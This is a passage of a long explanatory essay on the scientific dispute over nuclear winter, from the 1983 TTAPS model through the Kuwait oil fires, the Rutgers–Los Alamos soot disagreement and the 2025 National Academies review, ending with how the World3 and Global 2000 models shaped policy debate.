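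Later work tended to lower the estimates. At a conference in February 1986, some researchers presented estimates of the fuel in cities that were lower by as much as a factor of three. Others calculated that smoke particles would stick together, which could reduce optical depth by up to another factor of three. But *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986), which appeared in *Nature* that November, concluded that published values still allowed either comparatively minor effects on climate or massive ones.

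### Why the cooling shrank

In *Nuclear winter reappraised* (June 1986), Thompson and Schneider reported much less cooling for a given amount of smoke. Their new model included rain, the clumping of particles, dust, the scattering of sunlight, and the infrared heat that smoke absorbs and gives off.

The physicist Fred Singer had raised this last point in 1984, when he argued that particles might trap enough heat to warm the ground instead of cooling it. He had found a real omission but overestimated its effect. When the model included infrared heat, the ground was about 6°C warmer than in the same model without it, but it still cooled.

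Schneider had described the new results at the February conference, where, according to *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (Seitz, 1986), he said that July temperatures in the middle of the United States might stay above 50°F (10°C) after a 6,500-megaton war. July there normally averages about 24°C, so this would be a drop of up to about 14°C.

| Study | Smoke | Main features | Cooling of northern land |
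|---|---|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 | 225 Tg | One column, no ocean or seasons | 35°C, or about 25°C inland after the ocean correction |
| Aleksandrov and Stenchikov, 1983 | Similar to TTAPS | Coarse three-dimensional model | 20–40°C |
| Covey, Schneider and Thompson, 1984 | Optical depth of 3 | Ocean, winds and seasons, but fixed smoke | 25°C in July, 4°C in January |
| National Research Council, 1985 | 180 Tg baseline | Review | 10–20°C |
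| Thompson, 1985 | 180 Tg | Moving smoke, no rain | 23°C in July |
| Malone and colleagues, 1986 | 170 Tg | Moving smoke and rain | 20°C in July |
| SCOPE, 1986 | Several cases | Review | 10–20°C |
| Thompson and Schneider, 1986 | Several amounts | Rain, clumping, infrared heat, dust | Up to about 14°C in July, from Schneider's remark |

These figures cover different days and latitudes, so differences of two or three degrees mean little. The largest change came from mild sea air, which flowed far inland above the cold surface layer and mixed downward. This accounts for roughly ten of the original 35 degrees. Rain accounts for a few more, and infrared heat for about six. Most of the decline in predicted cooling therefore came from physics that the first model had left out.

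Thompson and Schneider said the theory's "global apocalyptic conclusions" had "a vanishingly low level of probability," but they did not call the remaining effects harmless. In letters to *Foreign Affairs*, the MIT political scientist George Rathjens and a colleague suggested that even "nuclear fall" might be too strong a name. Thompson and Schneider answered that a cooling of only 3.5°C between 10 and 30 degrees north might disrupt the monsoon rains and cause mass starvation.

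### Sagan's threshold

In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) based his policy argument on a "crude threshold, very roughly around 500 to 2,000 warheads," above which a war could set off the climatic catastrophe. The two superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads. He called the region above the threshold the "Doomsday Zone" and calculated that the United States had entered it around 1953 and the Soviet Union around 1966.

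Sagan argued that a convincing first strike, which would need 2,200 to 4,500 warheads, might ruin the attacker's own climate even if nobody fired back. A missile defense that let through 5 to 30% of a full attack could still fail to prevent a nuclear winter. If arsenals were well below the threshold, no accident or mad leader could cause one. Sagan therefore wanted to cut the world's arsenals by more than 90%. Since the threshold was uncertain, he advised governments to assume a value below the low end of his range.

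A footnote gives the threshold's physical basis as about 100 Tg of smoke released almost at once. The conversion from smoke to warheads relied heavily on the 100-megaton attack on cities, in which 1,000 warheads produced 135 Tg, about 60% of the baseline smoke. If smoke is proportional to the number of warheads, about 740 warheads would produce 100 Tg, which is within Sagan's range. But with the baseline's lower values for fuel and smoke, the same attack produces only about 14 Tg, and reaching 100 Tg takes some 7,000 warheads. Changing these inputs moves the threshold about tenfold, while Sagan's published range spans only a factor of four.

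Sagan was open about some of the other weaknesses. He wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that winds might reduce the cooling by about 30%, though he left this correction out of his argument "to provide a small margin of safety." But according to Seitz, a passage on mass extinction that Sagan quoted from a companion paper in *Science* did not appear in the published version.

Thompson and Schneider rejected the idea of a threshold between minor and major effects. They argued that cooling would vary greatly from place to place, and that the amount of smoke would depend on the targets as well as the number of weapons. The simulations support them, because cooling increased steadily as smoke rose from 60 to 180 Tg, with no jump near 100 Tg. How long the smoke lasted came closest to showing a threshold, increasing quickly between 5 and 60 Tg.

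Sagan replied that nobody could predict the targets, especially if irrational leaders chose them, and that arsenals should therefore fall below the level at which nuclear winter "could conceivably occur." He also questioned how low the NCAR group had placed the smoke in its model and how soon rain removed it. Turco did not dispute the new results but pointed out that a summer cooling of 5 to 10°C would badly damage farming.

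This reply treats the threshold as a safety margin, which does not require a sudden change in the climate. A safety margin still supports the case for smaller arsenals, but not the figure of 500 to 2,000. The lack of a sharp threshold also weakens any claim that a smaller war is safe. By Sagan's high estimate, about 440 warheads would produce 60 Tg of smoke, an amount that cooled the land by 10 to 14°C in the simulations.

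### Teller and Seitz

Edward Teller, a physicist at Livermore who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, argued mainly from uncertainty. In *Nature* in August 1984, he asked how much smoke rain would remove during the two weeks the smoke needed to spread, and how much soot burning oil would produce. He cited an observation over a forest fire in which the cloud above the smoke had removed many of the smallest particles. He judged a severe change in climate "dubious rather than robust" but conceded that nobody had ruled it out.

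Published smoke estimates range from 20 to 650 Tg, which supports his main point and is a good reason to distrust any single temperature prediction. But the uncertainty runs in both directions, so it gives no reason to assume that the effects would be mild.

*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) stresses that the theory's strongest opponents worked at weapons laboratories, which stood to gain from the arms buildup that nuclear winter called into question. The laboratories did have this interest, but some of their research supported the theory. Livermore found substantial cooling in 1983, and Los Alamos supplied the best evidence that smoke would stay aloft. *Nuclear winter: science and politics* (Martin, 1988) finds that politics influenced both the models' assumptions and the criticisms of them.

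Russell Seitz, a visiting scholar at Harvard, attacked the theory in the *Wall Street Journal* in November 1986. He described the TTAPS calculation as a long string of conjectures and compared it to 40 coin tosses that all had to come up heads, which he said was roughly as likely as being dealt a royal flush. Forty heads in a row is far less likely, with odds of about one in a trillion, compared with one in 650,000 for a royal flush.

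The comparison's more basic fault is that a coin toss has only two outcomes, while each input to the smoke formula is a quantity that may be too high or too low. If the burned area is half the assumed value, there is half as much smoke, and the rest of the calculation still holds. The chain of assumptions makes the answer uncertain, but not almost impossible. Seitz had a better argument when he said that the group had leaned toward the worst case for dozens of numbers, because such choices compound. The burned area assumed for cities, for example, was at the very top of the plausible range. But the Air Force reviewers reported in 1984 that the scientists they visited thought the early researchers had chosen middle values responsibly.

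His complaints about publicity were more specific. He wrote that the organizers had paid an $80,000 retainer to a public relations firm before the scientific review in April 1983, and that in the 1984 fiscal year they spent more on video and advertising than on the science. The *Science* paper referred readers to 136 pages of supporting data that the group had not published. He also quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had privately called the paper "an absolutely atrocious piece of science" but did not want to be accused of favoring nuclear war.

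Missing data are a serious fault in a paper that depends heavily on its inputs. The spending has no bearing on whether smoke cools the ground. Seitz also ended his account of the science too soon. He wrote that the effects had "headed downhill" as models improved, which was true of the estimated cooling, but he did not mention that the Los Alamos model had lengthened the estimated lifetime of the smoke in summer.

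### The Kuwait oil fires

In January 1991, as war with Iraq began, several of the same scientists applied the theory to Kuwait's oil wells, which Iraqi forces held and might set alight. Turco warned that if the wells burned for a month, three million tons of smoke could rise high into the air and darken as much as a fifth of the sky worldwide. Against the Current's *A Hard Rain's Goin' to Fall* (1991) reported that Sagan expected sunlight to loft the smoke too high for rain to remove it easily if the fires lasted into the spring. Discover (1992) traces these forecasts, and a similar one by Crutzen, to their work on nuclear winter. The scientists had assumed that oily soot would not mix with water, so 75 to 90% of it would escape the rain.

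In a debate with Sagan on the ABC program *Nightline*, Singer predicted that the smoke would rise only about 3,000 feet (900 meters) and rain out within days, an argument he recalled in a later article for the Independent Institute. *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted* reports that the British Meteorological Office and the Livermore group under MacCracken also expected little effect on the global climate. MacCracken compared the worst plausible smoke cloud to a bad day at the Los Angeles airport. He was not simply hostile to the theory, since in 1983 he had found that a nuclear war would cause severe cooling.

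Iraqi troops set fire to about 700 wells. According to Skeptoid, the wells burned for eight months and released about a million tons of smoke. Temperatures fell around the Persian Gulf but not worldwide. The atmospheric scientist Peter Hobbs measured the smoke from aircraft. He found that it blocked most of the sunlight near the fires but rose no higher than about 20,000 feet (6 km) and stayed in the air only a few days. Singer was therefore right about the rain and the climate, though the smoke rose several times higher than he had said. Sagan later discussed his error in his book *The Demon-Haunted World*.

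The fires were a fair test of two assumptions. Rain removed the oily soot much faster than the group had expected, and the smoke did not loft itself into the stratosphere, even though it was dark enough to hide the sun. The fires also tested the judgment of the forecasters, who had applied results for a large war to a much smaller source of smoke.

The Kuwait oil fires were a poor test of the effects of burning cities because they put too little smoke in the air at once. They emitted a million tons of smoke over eight months, or about 4,000 tons a day. If each day's smoke lasted five days, about 0.02 Tg was in the air at any time. The smallest amount in the Los Alamos runs was 5 Tg, 250 times as much, and even that mostly washed out.

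The heat of the Kuwait fires was also spread across hundreds of separate wells, each with a weak plume, whereas a firestorm burns many square kilometers at once. In one 1980s simulation of an intense city fire under an unstable summer sky, 44% of the soot rose into the stratosphere. In another study from that decade, almost all the smoke stayed below 4 km when the heat was cut to about 15% of a firestorm's. Kuwait's smoke behaved much like the smoke from the weaker simulated fires, but this did not settle how many burning cities would turn into firestorms.

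### The 1990 revision

The TTAPS group had revised its forecast in January 1990, the year before the Kuwait fires, in a *Science* review titled *Climate and Smoke*. The group adopted the results of the three-dimensional models. For the amounts of smoke it considered most likely in a full-scale war, it expected land at northern middle latitudes to cool by an average of 10 to 20°C in midsummer. Some places might freeze, and some might cool by as much as 35°C, the group's original headline figure for a whole continent.

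They maintained that the basic physics had held up, and they added dangers the first paper had not established, including monsoon disruption and severe ozone loss. The new average cooling was well below the 1983 figure but still dangerous for agriculture. In 1983 Sagan had cited an estimate that a cooling of 12 to 15°C would by itself end wheat and corn production in the United States, and the revised range included that amount.

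## Nuclear winter research since 2007

Ross recounts that most scientists stopped studying nuclear winter for nearly two decades after the Cold War. In 2007 several veterans of the 1980s debate returned to it with modern climate models. They included Toon and Turco of the TTAPS group and Stenchikov, who had helped run the first three-dimensional simulation. Working with Alan Robock of Rutgers University, they first modeled a war between two minor nuclear powers.

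### A hundred small weapons

*Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007) considers a war in which two subtropical countries each explode 50 weapons over the other's most populated areas. Each weapon has a yield of 15 kilotons, about the same as the Hiroshima bomb, so the war totals 1.5 megatons, compared with 100 megatons for the smallest war in the TTAPS study. A companion study estimated that the fires would put 1 to 5 Tg of soot into the upper troposphere, after allowing for black rain. Robock and colleagues used 5 Tg in their main case and released it over Pakistan in mid-May.

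Their model extended to an altitude of 80 km and included a full ocean. The 1980s models had much lower ceilings, which limited how far smoke could rise. In the new runs, sunlight heated the soot and made it rise nearly to the top of the stratosphere, far above any rain. After six years, 37% of it was still in the air, whereas particles from a typical volcanic eruption drop to that share in one year.

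In the simulation, the world cooled by an average of 1.25°C for several years and was still 0.5°C colder after ten. Cooling reached several degrees over large parts of North America and Eurasia, including most grain-growing regions, and global precipitation fell by about 10%. Robock and colleagues wrote that the explosions and fires could kill about as many people as the Second World War. They gave no estimate of famine deaths and called for more research on farming.

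The model had earlier reproduced how long volcanic particles stay in the stratosphere. That is a fair test of how it moves and removes particles at that height, but not of self-lofting, because volcanic particles absorb little sunlight. Robock and colleagues also tried releasing the soot near the ground. About half of it was gone within 15 days, and the rest still reached the stratosphere. When they released 1 Tg instead of 5, the cooling was about a fifth as large. At this scale, cooling is roughly proportional to the amount of soot, and the well-known figure of 1.25°C comes from the top of the estimated range for soot.

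Smoke amounts in these studies are not directly comparable with those from the 1980s. The TTAPS group counted all the smoke, but modern studies usually count only its black carbon and treat that carbon as pure. In the 2007 model, each gram of black carbon absorbed about three times as much light as a gram of TTAPS smoke. At the 2007 value, 5 Tg spread evenly over the Earth would absorb about 6% of the light from an overhead sun, compared with 2% at the TTAPS value. Robock and colleagues acknowledged that smoke from real cities might contain other material that reflects more light.

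*Multi-Decadal Global Cooling and Unprecedented Ozone Loss Following a Regional Nuclear Conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2014) simulated the 5 Tg war again, now explicitly between India and Pakistan, using a model that included atmospheric chemistry. In these runs the soot lasted even longer, and the ozone layer thinned by 20 to 25%.

### From 150 Tg to famine

*Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) simulated the largest war the two countries' arsenals seemed to allow. In this scenario, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each burn urban areas and put 150 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere. Only 30 to 40% of normal sunlight reaches the ground for the first six months. After a year the world is 9.5°C colder on average, and summer temperatures are below freezing over much of the Northern Hemisphere.

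Coupe and colleagues compared this run with a 2007 simulation of the same war in the older model. In the new model, soot particles could stick together, so they fell out sooner. After ten years, less than 2 Tg of soot remained in the new model and 19 Tg in the old one, but global temperatures in the two runs had differed by less than 0.2°C after one year. The comparison supports the climate calculation, but it doesn't test whether a war would produce 150 Tg of soot, because both runs started with that amount.

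Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock*, turned the cooling into deaths. They fed the climate results into models of major crops and wild-caught fish and estimated the change in livestock production. They covered six wars:

| Weapons | Yield of each (kilotons) | Soot (Tg) | Direct deaths | Approximate cooling over farmland in year 2 |
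|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 million | 1–2°C |
| 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 million | 3–4°C |
| 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 million | 4–6°C |
| 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 million | 6–7°C |
| 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 million | 6–8°C |
| 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 million | 12–16°C |

Doubling the number of 100-kiloton weapons from 250 to 500 increases the soot only from 37 Tg to 47 Tg, presumably because the first weapons hit the cities with the most flammable material. The number of warheads is therefore a poor guide to the amount of soot, which was also a problem with Sagan's threshold.

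Xia and colleagues estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The 2 billion figure comes from the larger India–Pakistan wars in the table, not the 5 Tg case. Common Dreams (2022) reported that average calorie production would fall by 90% about four years after the war between the United States and Russia.

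These totals assume that nobody responds effectively, such as by switching rapidly to other foods. Xia and colleagues found that measures like wasting less food would help only a little. Other researchers think that a well-prepared world could feed everyone even after 150 Tg of soot. The death estimates therefore depend on a guess about human behavior as well as on the soot and the climate.

A study from May 2026 extends the same scenarios to ultraviolet light. Soot heats the stratosphere and destroys ozone, which lets in more ultraviolet, but it also shades the ground. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, calculated the net effect on skin cancer:

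| Soot | Change in skin cancer deaths in the first 10–15 years | Largest change over the following century |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 5,300 to 9,800 more | 75,000 more |
| 150 Tg | About 8,500 fewer | About 17,000 fewer |

The larger war causes fewer skin cancer deaths because its soot blocks so much light in the early years. Xu and colleagues used the year 2000 population, ignored deaths from the war and famine, and assumed people would spend as much time outdoors as before. They also reported a 2025 simulation that included chlorine and bromine from burning cities, in which 5 Tg of soot destroyed about 40% of the world's ozone, nearly double the earlier estimates. The cancer deaths are few compared with famine deaths, and they too depend on 5 Tg of soot reaching the upper atmosphere.

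### Simulating the fire

In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos challenged the estimate of 5 Tg of soot. Robock, Toon and their collaborators, often called the Rutgers group, had estimated the amount of soot and then placed it high in the atmosphere in their climate model. The Los Alamos team instead simulated a 15-kiloton explosion, the fire it started and the rise of the smoke, then fed the result into a global climate model. For the same war of 100 weapons, they found that about 0.2 Tg would reach the stratosphere and significant cooling was unlikely.

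| 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | Rutgers group | Los Alamos, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel (kg per m²) | 280–350 | About 9 |
| Soot produced | 6.25 Tg | 3.2 Tg |
| Share that reaches the stratosphere | 80% | 6.5% |
| Soot in the stratosphere | 5 Tg | 0.2 Tg |

The two teams' final figures differ by a factor of about 25. Soot production accounts for a factor of two, and lofting accounts for the remaining factor of about twelve. Their fuel estimates differ about thirtyfold, so Los Alamos must have made other assumptions that raised its soot production. But fuel also affects lofting, because a hotter fire drives smoke higher.

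The fuel estimates differ widely because the teams based them on different places. The Rutgers group scaled up from Hamburg and other cities that burned in the Second World War, and got about three times the amount that the TTAPS group had assumed for city centers. The Los Alamos team used satellite images of an Atlanta suburb that included a golf course. Fires in the Second World War suggest that a firestorm, in which rising air pulls in wind from every side, needs at least 40 kg of fuel per square meter. Hiroshima, which burned in a firestorm, had about 100 kg per square meter.

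Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the Atlanta suburb did not represent crowded Indian and Pakistani cities well, and that the simulation had too little fuel to produce a firestorm. Reisner and colleagues conceded that their fuel estimate might be too low and ran two more simulations, one near the firestorm threshold and one with 720 kg of fuel per square meter. The second clearly produced a firestorm, with winds of nearly 180 meters per second. But the amount of fuel burned did not rise in proportion to the amount available, partly because the fire ran short of oxygen. They concluded that no amount of fuel would put more than 1.3 Tg into the stratosphere.

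This answer narrowed the gap from a factor of 25 to about four and showed that firestorms were only part of the disagreement. One analyst calculated from the published figures that about 6% of the soot reached the stratosphere in the first 40 minutes whether or not the simulated fire became a firestorm.

In 2020, Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Livermore varied the amount of fuel burned in their simulations rather than trying to settle how much a city contains. When 10 kg burned per square meter, little soot reached the stratosphere and the air soon cleared. At 50 kg or more, a significant amount reached it. At 160 kg, the shock to the climate lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 14 in the Rutgers group's work.

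Wagman and colleagues released 5 Tg of soot per 100 fires in every case, to match the earlier studies. Their work therefore independently tests how high soot rises, but not how much soot fires produce. Their results support the Rutgers group if dense cities burn thoroughly and Los Alamos if they do not.

### Dry air and damp air

The Los Alamos fire burned in dry air, and later studies of smoke plumes suggest that this matters a great deal. Water vapor rising above a fire releases heat as it condenses into cloud, which makes the plume more buoyant and pushes the smoke higher.

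Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues (2020), in *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires*, measured the effect by simulating the same fires in different weather. The smaller fire had a radius of 2 km, about the area that a 15-kiloton weapon would ignite. These are some of the results after 90 minutes:

| Humidity | Wind (meters per second) | Smoke above 9 km | Smoke above 12 km |
|---|---|---|---|
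| 0% | 0.5 | 15% | 1.3% |
| 0% | 2.5 | 9% | 0.2% |
| 0% | 7.5 | 0.01% | 0% |
| 25% | 2.5 | 7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 15% | 1.0% |
| 75% | 2.5 | 31% | 6.9% |

Raising the humidity from zero to 75% put more than thirty times as much smoke into the stratosphere, which began at 12 km in this model. Strong wind reduced the amount of smoke that reached the stratosphere from the smaller fire. Los Alamos had assumed dry air and a wind of 6 meters per second, and both choices tend to keep smoke at lower altitudes.

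Even the most humid run lofted only 7% of the smoke to the stratosphere, much closer to the Los Alamos figure than to the Rutgers group's 80%. But Redfern and colleagues used only 13 kg of logging debris per square meter as fuel, and no firestorm formed. They also left out self-lofting, which might later raise much of the smoke that stopped between 9 and 12 km. The study was not a neutral assessment, since Toon and Bardeen were co-authors.

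In 2022, Nathanael Tarshish and David Romps found that a firestorm's plume needs the heat from condensing water to reach the stratosphere, and that a relative humidity of about 50% is enough. They wrote that "dry simulations should not be used to investigate firestorm plume lofting" and named the 2018 Los Alamos study as an example.

This is the most damaging criticism of the Los Alamos result, because it concerns the physics that accounts for most of the difference. It also applies to the high-fuel simulations of 2019 if they too used dry air. But it does not show that modern cities would burn in firestorms, nor does it establish the 80% figure. The condensing water that lifts smoke can also wash it out, and researchers still know little about how much soot a plume would lose this way.

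The Los Alamos and Rutgers groups largely agree about what would happen once soot reached the stratosphere. They used the same global climate model, and neither disputes that 50 Tg of soot there would cool the world sharply. Los Alamos has studied only a war with 100 small weapons. If its original 25-fold reduction also applied to a war between the United States and Russia, 150 Tg would become 6 Tg. But it might not apply, because larger weapons burn larger areas and might start firestorms more easily.

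### The National Academies study

Congress ordered a review in the defense act for 2021, and the National Academies published it on June 25, 2025. In the first phase, the committee used classified information to examine the government's computer modeling of source terms. The second phase was public and covered the sequence from explosions to effects on society. Radioactive fallout was outside its scope.

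The committee proposed four war scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It assumed that countries would fire about half of their weapons and keep the rest to deter others, and it criticized earlier studies that had used whole arsenals. The largest scenario has fewer than half as many warheads as the war behind the 150 Tg estimate. If soot were proportional to warheads and every warhead hit a city, 2,000 warheads of the same size would produce about 68 Tg. Many would hit military targets instead, which would reduce the soot. But the first warheads hit the cities with the most fuel, so using fewer weapons might not reduce soot proportionally.

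The committee ran no models and did not say how much cooling or famine any of its four war scenarios would cause. It judged that scientists understand the climate relatively well but know much less about how people would use the weapons, how cities would burn, and how societies would respond. It wrote that uncertainty "accumulates over the entire assessment pathway," so nobody could predict precise outcomes for a particular war.

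That is true of the chain as a whole, but not every link widens the range. The committee noted that the loss of sunlight may level off once smoke is thick enough, a point Lindzen had made about the early studies. Uncertainty about soot therefore matters most for small and medium wars, where the two camps disagree most openly.

The committee identified gaps that researchers could fill. Fuel data are much better for forests than for cities, and existing fire models cannot handle rubble or crowded streets. The committee asked modelers to try a range of heights for the smoke instead of assuming one. Its main recommendation was a series of model intercomparison projects, in which different teams run their models on the same inputs. In the dispute between Rutgers and Los Alamos, such a project could have separated the effects of fuel and humidity much sooner.

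No agency has acted on this advice, according to *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (CISAC, 2026), Toon's summary of a lecture he was to give at Stanford on October 13, 2026. He wrote that "no federal agency has developed a research program" and that agencies had avoided one for 40 years. He added that nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings, and that satellite surveys of buildings could now improve estimates of fuel. Measuring the smoke and surveying the buildings would cost little relative to the importance of the question, and neither requires nuclear research.

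The next major assessment, due from the United Nations panel in 2027, will be the first UN study of the subject since 1988. Ross reports that China was the only nuclear-armed country to vote for the study and that the United States abstained. The panel was still working in November 2026, according to *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from Pugwash, an international organization of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons.

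### Whether findings follow employers

Ross argues that the conflict of interest he sees at the weapons laboratories in the 1980s persists. University and civilian government scientists usually find severe cooling, while scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore, which now belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), usually stress uncertainty and milder outcomes.

Ross also criticizes laboratory scientists, who he says do not work with the university teams and refer to "the nuclear winter community" as if they were not part of it. In 2023 the Los Alamos scientist Manvendra Dubey told the National Academies committee that the subject had implications for national security and that scientists should be "very even handed." Ross answers that preferring moderate estimates regardless of what the observations show is itself a bias.

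The pattern fits the 2018 dispute well but the Livermore study less well. Livermore belongs to the same weapons complex, yet its scientists found a lasting climate shock when dense fuel burned. The shock was shorter than the one the Rutgers group found, which Ross could cite as support for his view.

The sample is also too small to isolate the influence of employers. At least two of Robock, Toon and Bardeen co-wrote each of the papers led by Robock, Mills, Coupe, Xia, Xu and Redfern, so the comparison is between one network of university and civilian scientists and two weapons laboratories. Any difference in their findings could come from their employers, their methods, their choice of cities or their opinions about nuclear weapons.

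Bias could run in either direction. Assuming a thinly built suburb and dry air lowered the Los Alamos estimate. The Rutgers group used the top of its range for the small war and all the weapons allowed by treaty for the large one. Critics say the group has a motive too, since fear of nuclear winter might deter war. A team's employer and opinions may help explain why it chose an assumption, but they cannot show that the assumption is wrong. Tarshish and Romps found the weakness in the dry-air simulations by studying plumes.

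Ross's argument is more useful for deciding who should run future research. The National Academies recommended that the NNSA convene experts on war scenarios and coordinate the mapping of fuel in cities. The agency behind one side of the dispute would then control two of the most important inputs in that dispute. That is a good reason to involve outside scientists and publish the data.

### One distribution from two camps

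Some writers report both results without choosing between them. *Extinction of the human species*, for example, cites the billions of deaths estimated by Xia and colleagues, then notes that Reisner and colleagues predict less soot. Anyone comparing nuclear winter with other risks needs to decide how much weight to give each side.

One independent analyst tried to do this with a single probability distribution. For the war with 100 small weapons, the analyst assumed a 5% chance of more than 5 Tg of soot, the Rutgers group's figure, and a 5% chance of less than 0.0044 Tg. The analyst then factored in the larger weapons of the major powers, forecasts of how many they would use, and the share aimed at cities, which averaged 30%. In this model, 20% of wars with at least 100 detonations cool the land by 1°C or more, and 1% cool it by 4°C or more.

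The low estimate has a large effect on these results. The analyst started from the Los Alamos figure of 0.2 Tg and reduced it because only some soot reaches the stratosphere. But 6.5% of 3.2 Tg is already 0.2 Tg, so the analyst appears to have subtracted the same loss twice. The distribution was lognormal, which means that its median is the square root of the product of the two limits:

√(0.0044 × 5) ≈ 0.15 Tg

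In the model, the soot has an even chance of being below 0.15 Tg, which is less than Los Alamos had estimated. When the analyst raised the low estimate to 0.5 Tg, the predicted cooling increased greatly.

A critic who had reviewed the same studies objected to the shape of the distribution. The critic argued that a city either burns in a firestorm that lofts its soot or does not, so the two results are not opposite ends of a smooth range. The critic proposed estimating how many detonations would start firestorms and calculating the soot from that number. The analyst agreed that this was the central question but had found no fair way to weight the answers, and called the chosen distribution "highly subjective."

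The shape of the probability distribution matters as much as its limits. Under the analyst's distribution, the chance of more than 2.5 Tg is about 9%. If the true figure were instead equally likely to be the Rutgers group's 5 Tg or Los Alamos's 0.2 Tg, with nothing in between, the chance would be 50%.

The critic's proposal also has a problem, because the Los Alamos team simulated a firestorm and still found that it lifted little soot. A better model would need separate probabilities for whether a firestorm forms and for how much soot it lifts. Humidity would affect how much soot rises, and researchers can study that effect without a war. The critic guessed 20 to 50 Tg of soot for a full war between Russia and NATO with many attacks on cities, well below 150 Tg but enough to devastate farming in an unprepared world.

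## What the two models did to policy debate

Politicians took up both models long before scientists had finished arguing about them. One European official was using World3's results a month before *The Limits to Growth* appeared, and Sagan published his case for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals the same winter as the TTAPS paper. People have since credited or blamed the models for much of what governments did next. Some of these effects are documented, because an official cited the model or a government set up a committee in response to it. Others are inferences from timing, and governments in those years had many other reasons for the same policies.

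### Mansholt's letter

Sicco Mansholt, a Dutch Labour politician and vice-president of the European Commission, had spent years pushing European farmers to produce more. Late in 1971 he read an advance copy of the MIT report. In a letter of February 9, 1972, to the Commission's president, Franco Maria Malfatti, he set out what he thought should follow from it (Mansholt 1972). He admitted that nobody yet knew "how exact the calculations are" but thought their general line was clear enough to build on.

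Mansholt wanted Europe to stop maximizing gross national product and aim for "gross national utility" instead, though he was not sure anyone could measure it. A central European plan would guide national ones, and a five-year plan would move industry to clean production and recycling. Goods made that way would get certificates, lower sales taxes and tariff-free entry, while other imports would face a penalty. Car owners would pay heavy taxes for a car's first five years, less for the next five and then nothing, to encourage them to keep their cars longer. He also suggested ending state aid to large families, and he accepted that material living standards would fall.

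World3's stable run supported his general aim, but the model had no countries, taxes or tariffs, so it could not show whether any of these measures would work.

The letter soon leaked. *The Left-Wing Case for Austerity* (Di Donato, 2026) recounts how the French Communist Party used it in a campaign against the European Community. The party's leader, Georges Marchais, called the program "an extreme Malthusian policy" that would produce a Europe of misery. France's conservative president, Georges Pompidou, also attacked Mansholt, according to Martinez-Alier (2014). The Club of Rome did too, and Alexander King, one of its leading members, wrote to Malfatti that Mansholt had misread the findings and that the club did not favor zero growth.

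Mansholt became president of the Commission later in 1972 but held the post for only ten months and did not turn his plan into policy. He also led a committee of Dutch left-wing parties that took up the model's themes, to a cool reception. American diplomats in The Hague reported a poll in which 17% of Dutch voters knew what the Club of Rome was. Another 27% had heard of it but thought it was a church body that nominated bishops or a society of Italian scholars.

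The best-documented effect was on Mansholt. He recalled in his memoirs that he had never realized how closely energy, food, population and industry were connected. But his biographer says he began to change his mind in about 1968, three years before he saw the report.

### Britain and West Germany

Governments could also respond to the models without accepting their conclusions. *Towards The Limits to Growth?* (Seefried 2011) reports that in 1971–72 the British government set up a committee of several ministries on future world trends, partly in response to Forrester's *World Dynamics*. The committee worried about population growth in poorer countries and Britain's dependence on imported food and raw materials, but criticism of economic growth played no part in its work.

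West Germans were more willing to question growth itself. In 1972 the Social Democrats campaigned on "quality of life," and the government acknowledged a basic tension between economic growth and protecting the environment. Seefried considers criticism of growth one of the factors that led to the founding of the Green party. But the government had created its environment department in 1969–70, before either world model existed, so the models cannot have caused it.

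The 1973 oil crisis at first seemed to confirm that resources were running short, and it revived interest in *The Limits to Growth*. Once the recession set in, people associated zero growth with unemployment, and enthusiasm faded. Both changes in opinion followed events that had little to do with whether World3 was right.

### Global 2000 and Reagan's reply

American officials said even less about World3. In *The Influence of Limits to Growth and Global 2000 on U.S. Environmental Governance*, Lerner, Fujikura and colleagues (2016) report that the executive branch declined to comment on *The Limits to Growth* because it had no global model of its own. Richard Frandsen, a lawyer for the House energy committee from 1977 to 2009, had not heard of the book until the researchers contacted him.

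In May 1977 President Jimmy Carter ordered a study of population, resources and the environment up to 2000. Thirteen federal agencies took part. The staff took models that the agencies already used, made their assumptions consistent and linked them, instead of building a new world model. They finished a draft in six months, but the review took two years. Some reviewers wanted to weaken the findings, and White House press staff feared more bad news before an election.

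*The Global 2000 Report to the President*, released in July 1980, concluded that if present trends continued, the world of 2000 would be more crowded, more polluted and less stable. Gus Speth, who supervised the study, told Lerner and colleagues that *The Limits to Growth* "never figured very prominently" in his discussions with the study's director. The resemblance between the two reports is weak evidence that one led to the other.

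Carter lost the election to Ronald Reagan that November. During the campaign, Reagan had said he did not think anyone could predict so far ahead, because projections could not foresee new technology. His administration later objected to the report's "call for governmental supervision and control" and said its own priorities were technological advance and economic expansion. This later objection was mainly to the remedy, since a person could accept every projection in Global 2000 and still prefer to leave the response to markets.

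Reagan also criticized *The Limits to Growth* by name, telling students at the University of South Carolina on September 20, 1983, that its title "said it all" (Reagan Library, 1983). He said the Depression had been a better time to talk about limits to growth, and pointed out that Americans had since become far richer. He argued that oil had been useless until people invented engines, that sand had become the raw material for silicon chips, and that there were "no limits on the human capacity for intelligence, imagination, and wonder."

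The examples of oil and sand express the economists' serious argument about substitution in plain language. The Depression is a poor comparison, because mass unemployment was not a shortage of resources. Reagan had also changed his position. In 1980 he doubted that anyone could foresee the long-term future, but his later claim of "no limits" was about that same future, and it was stronger than anything in Global 2000.

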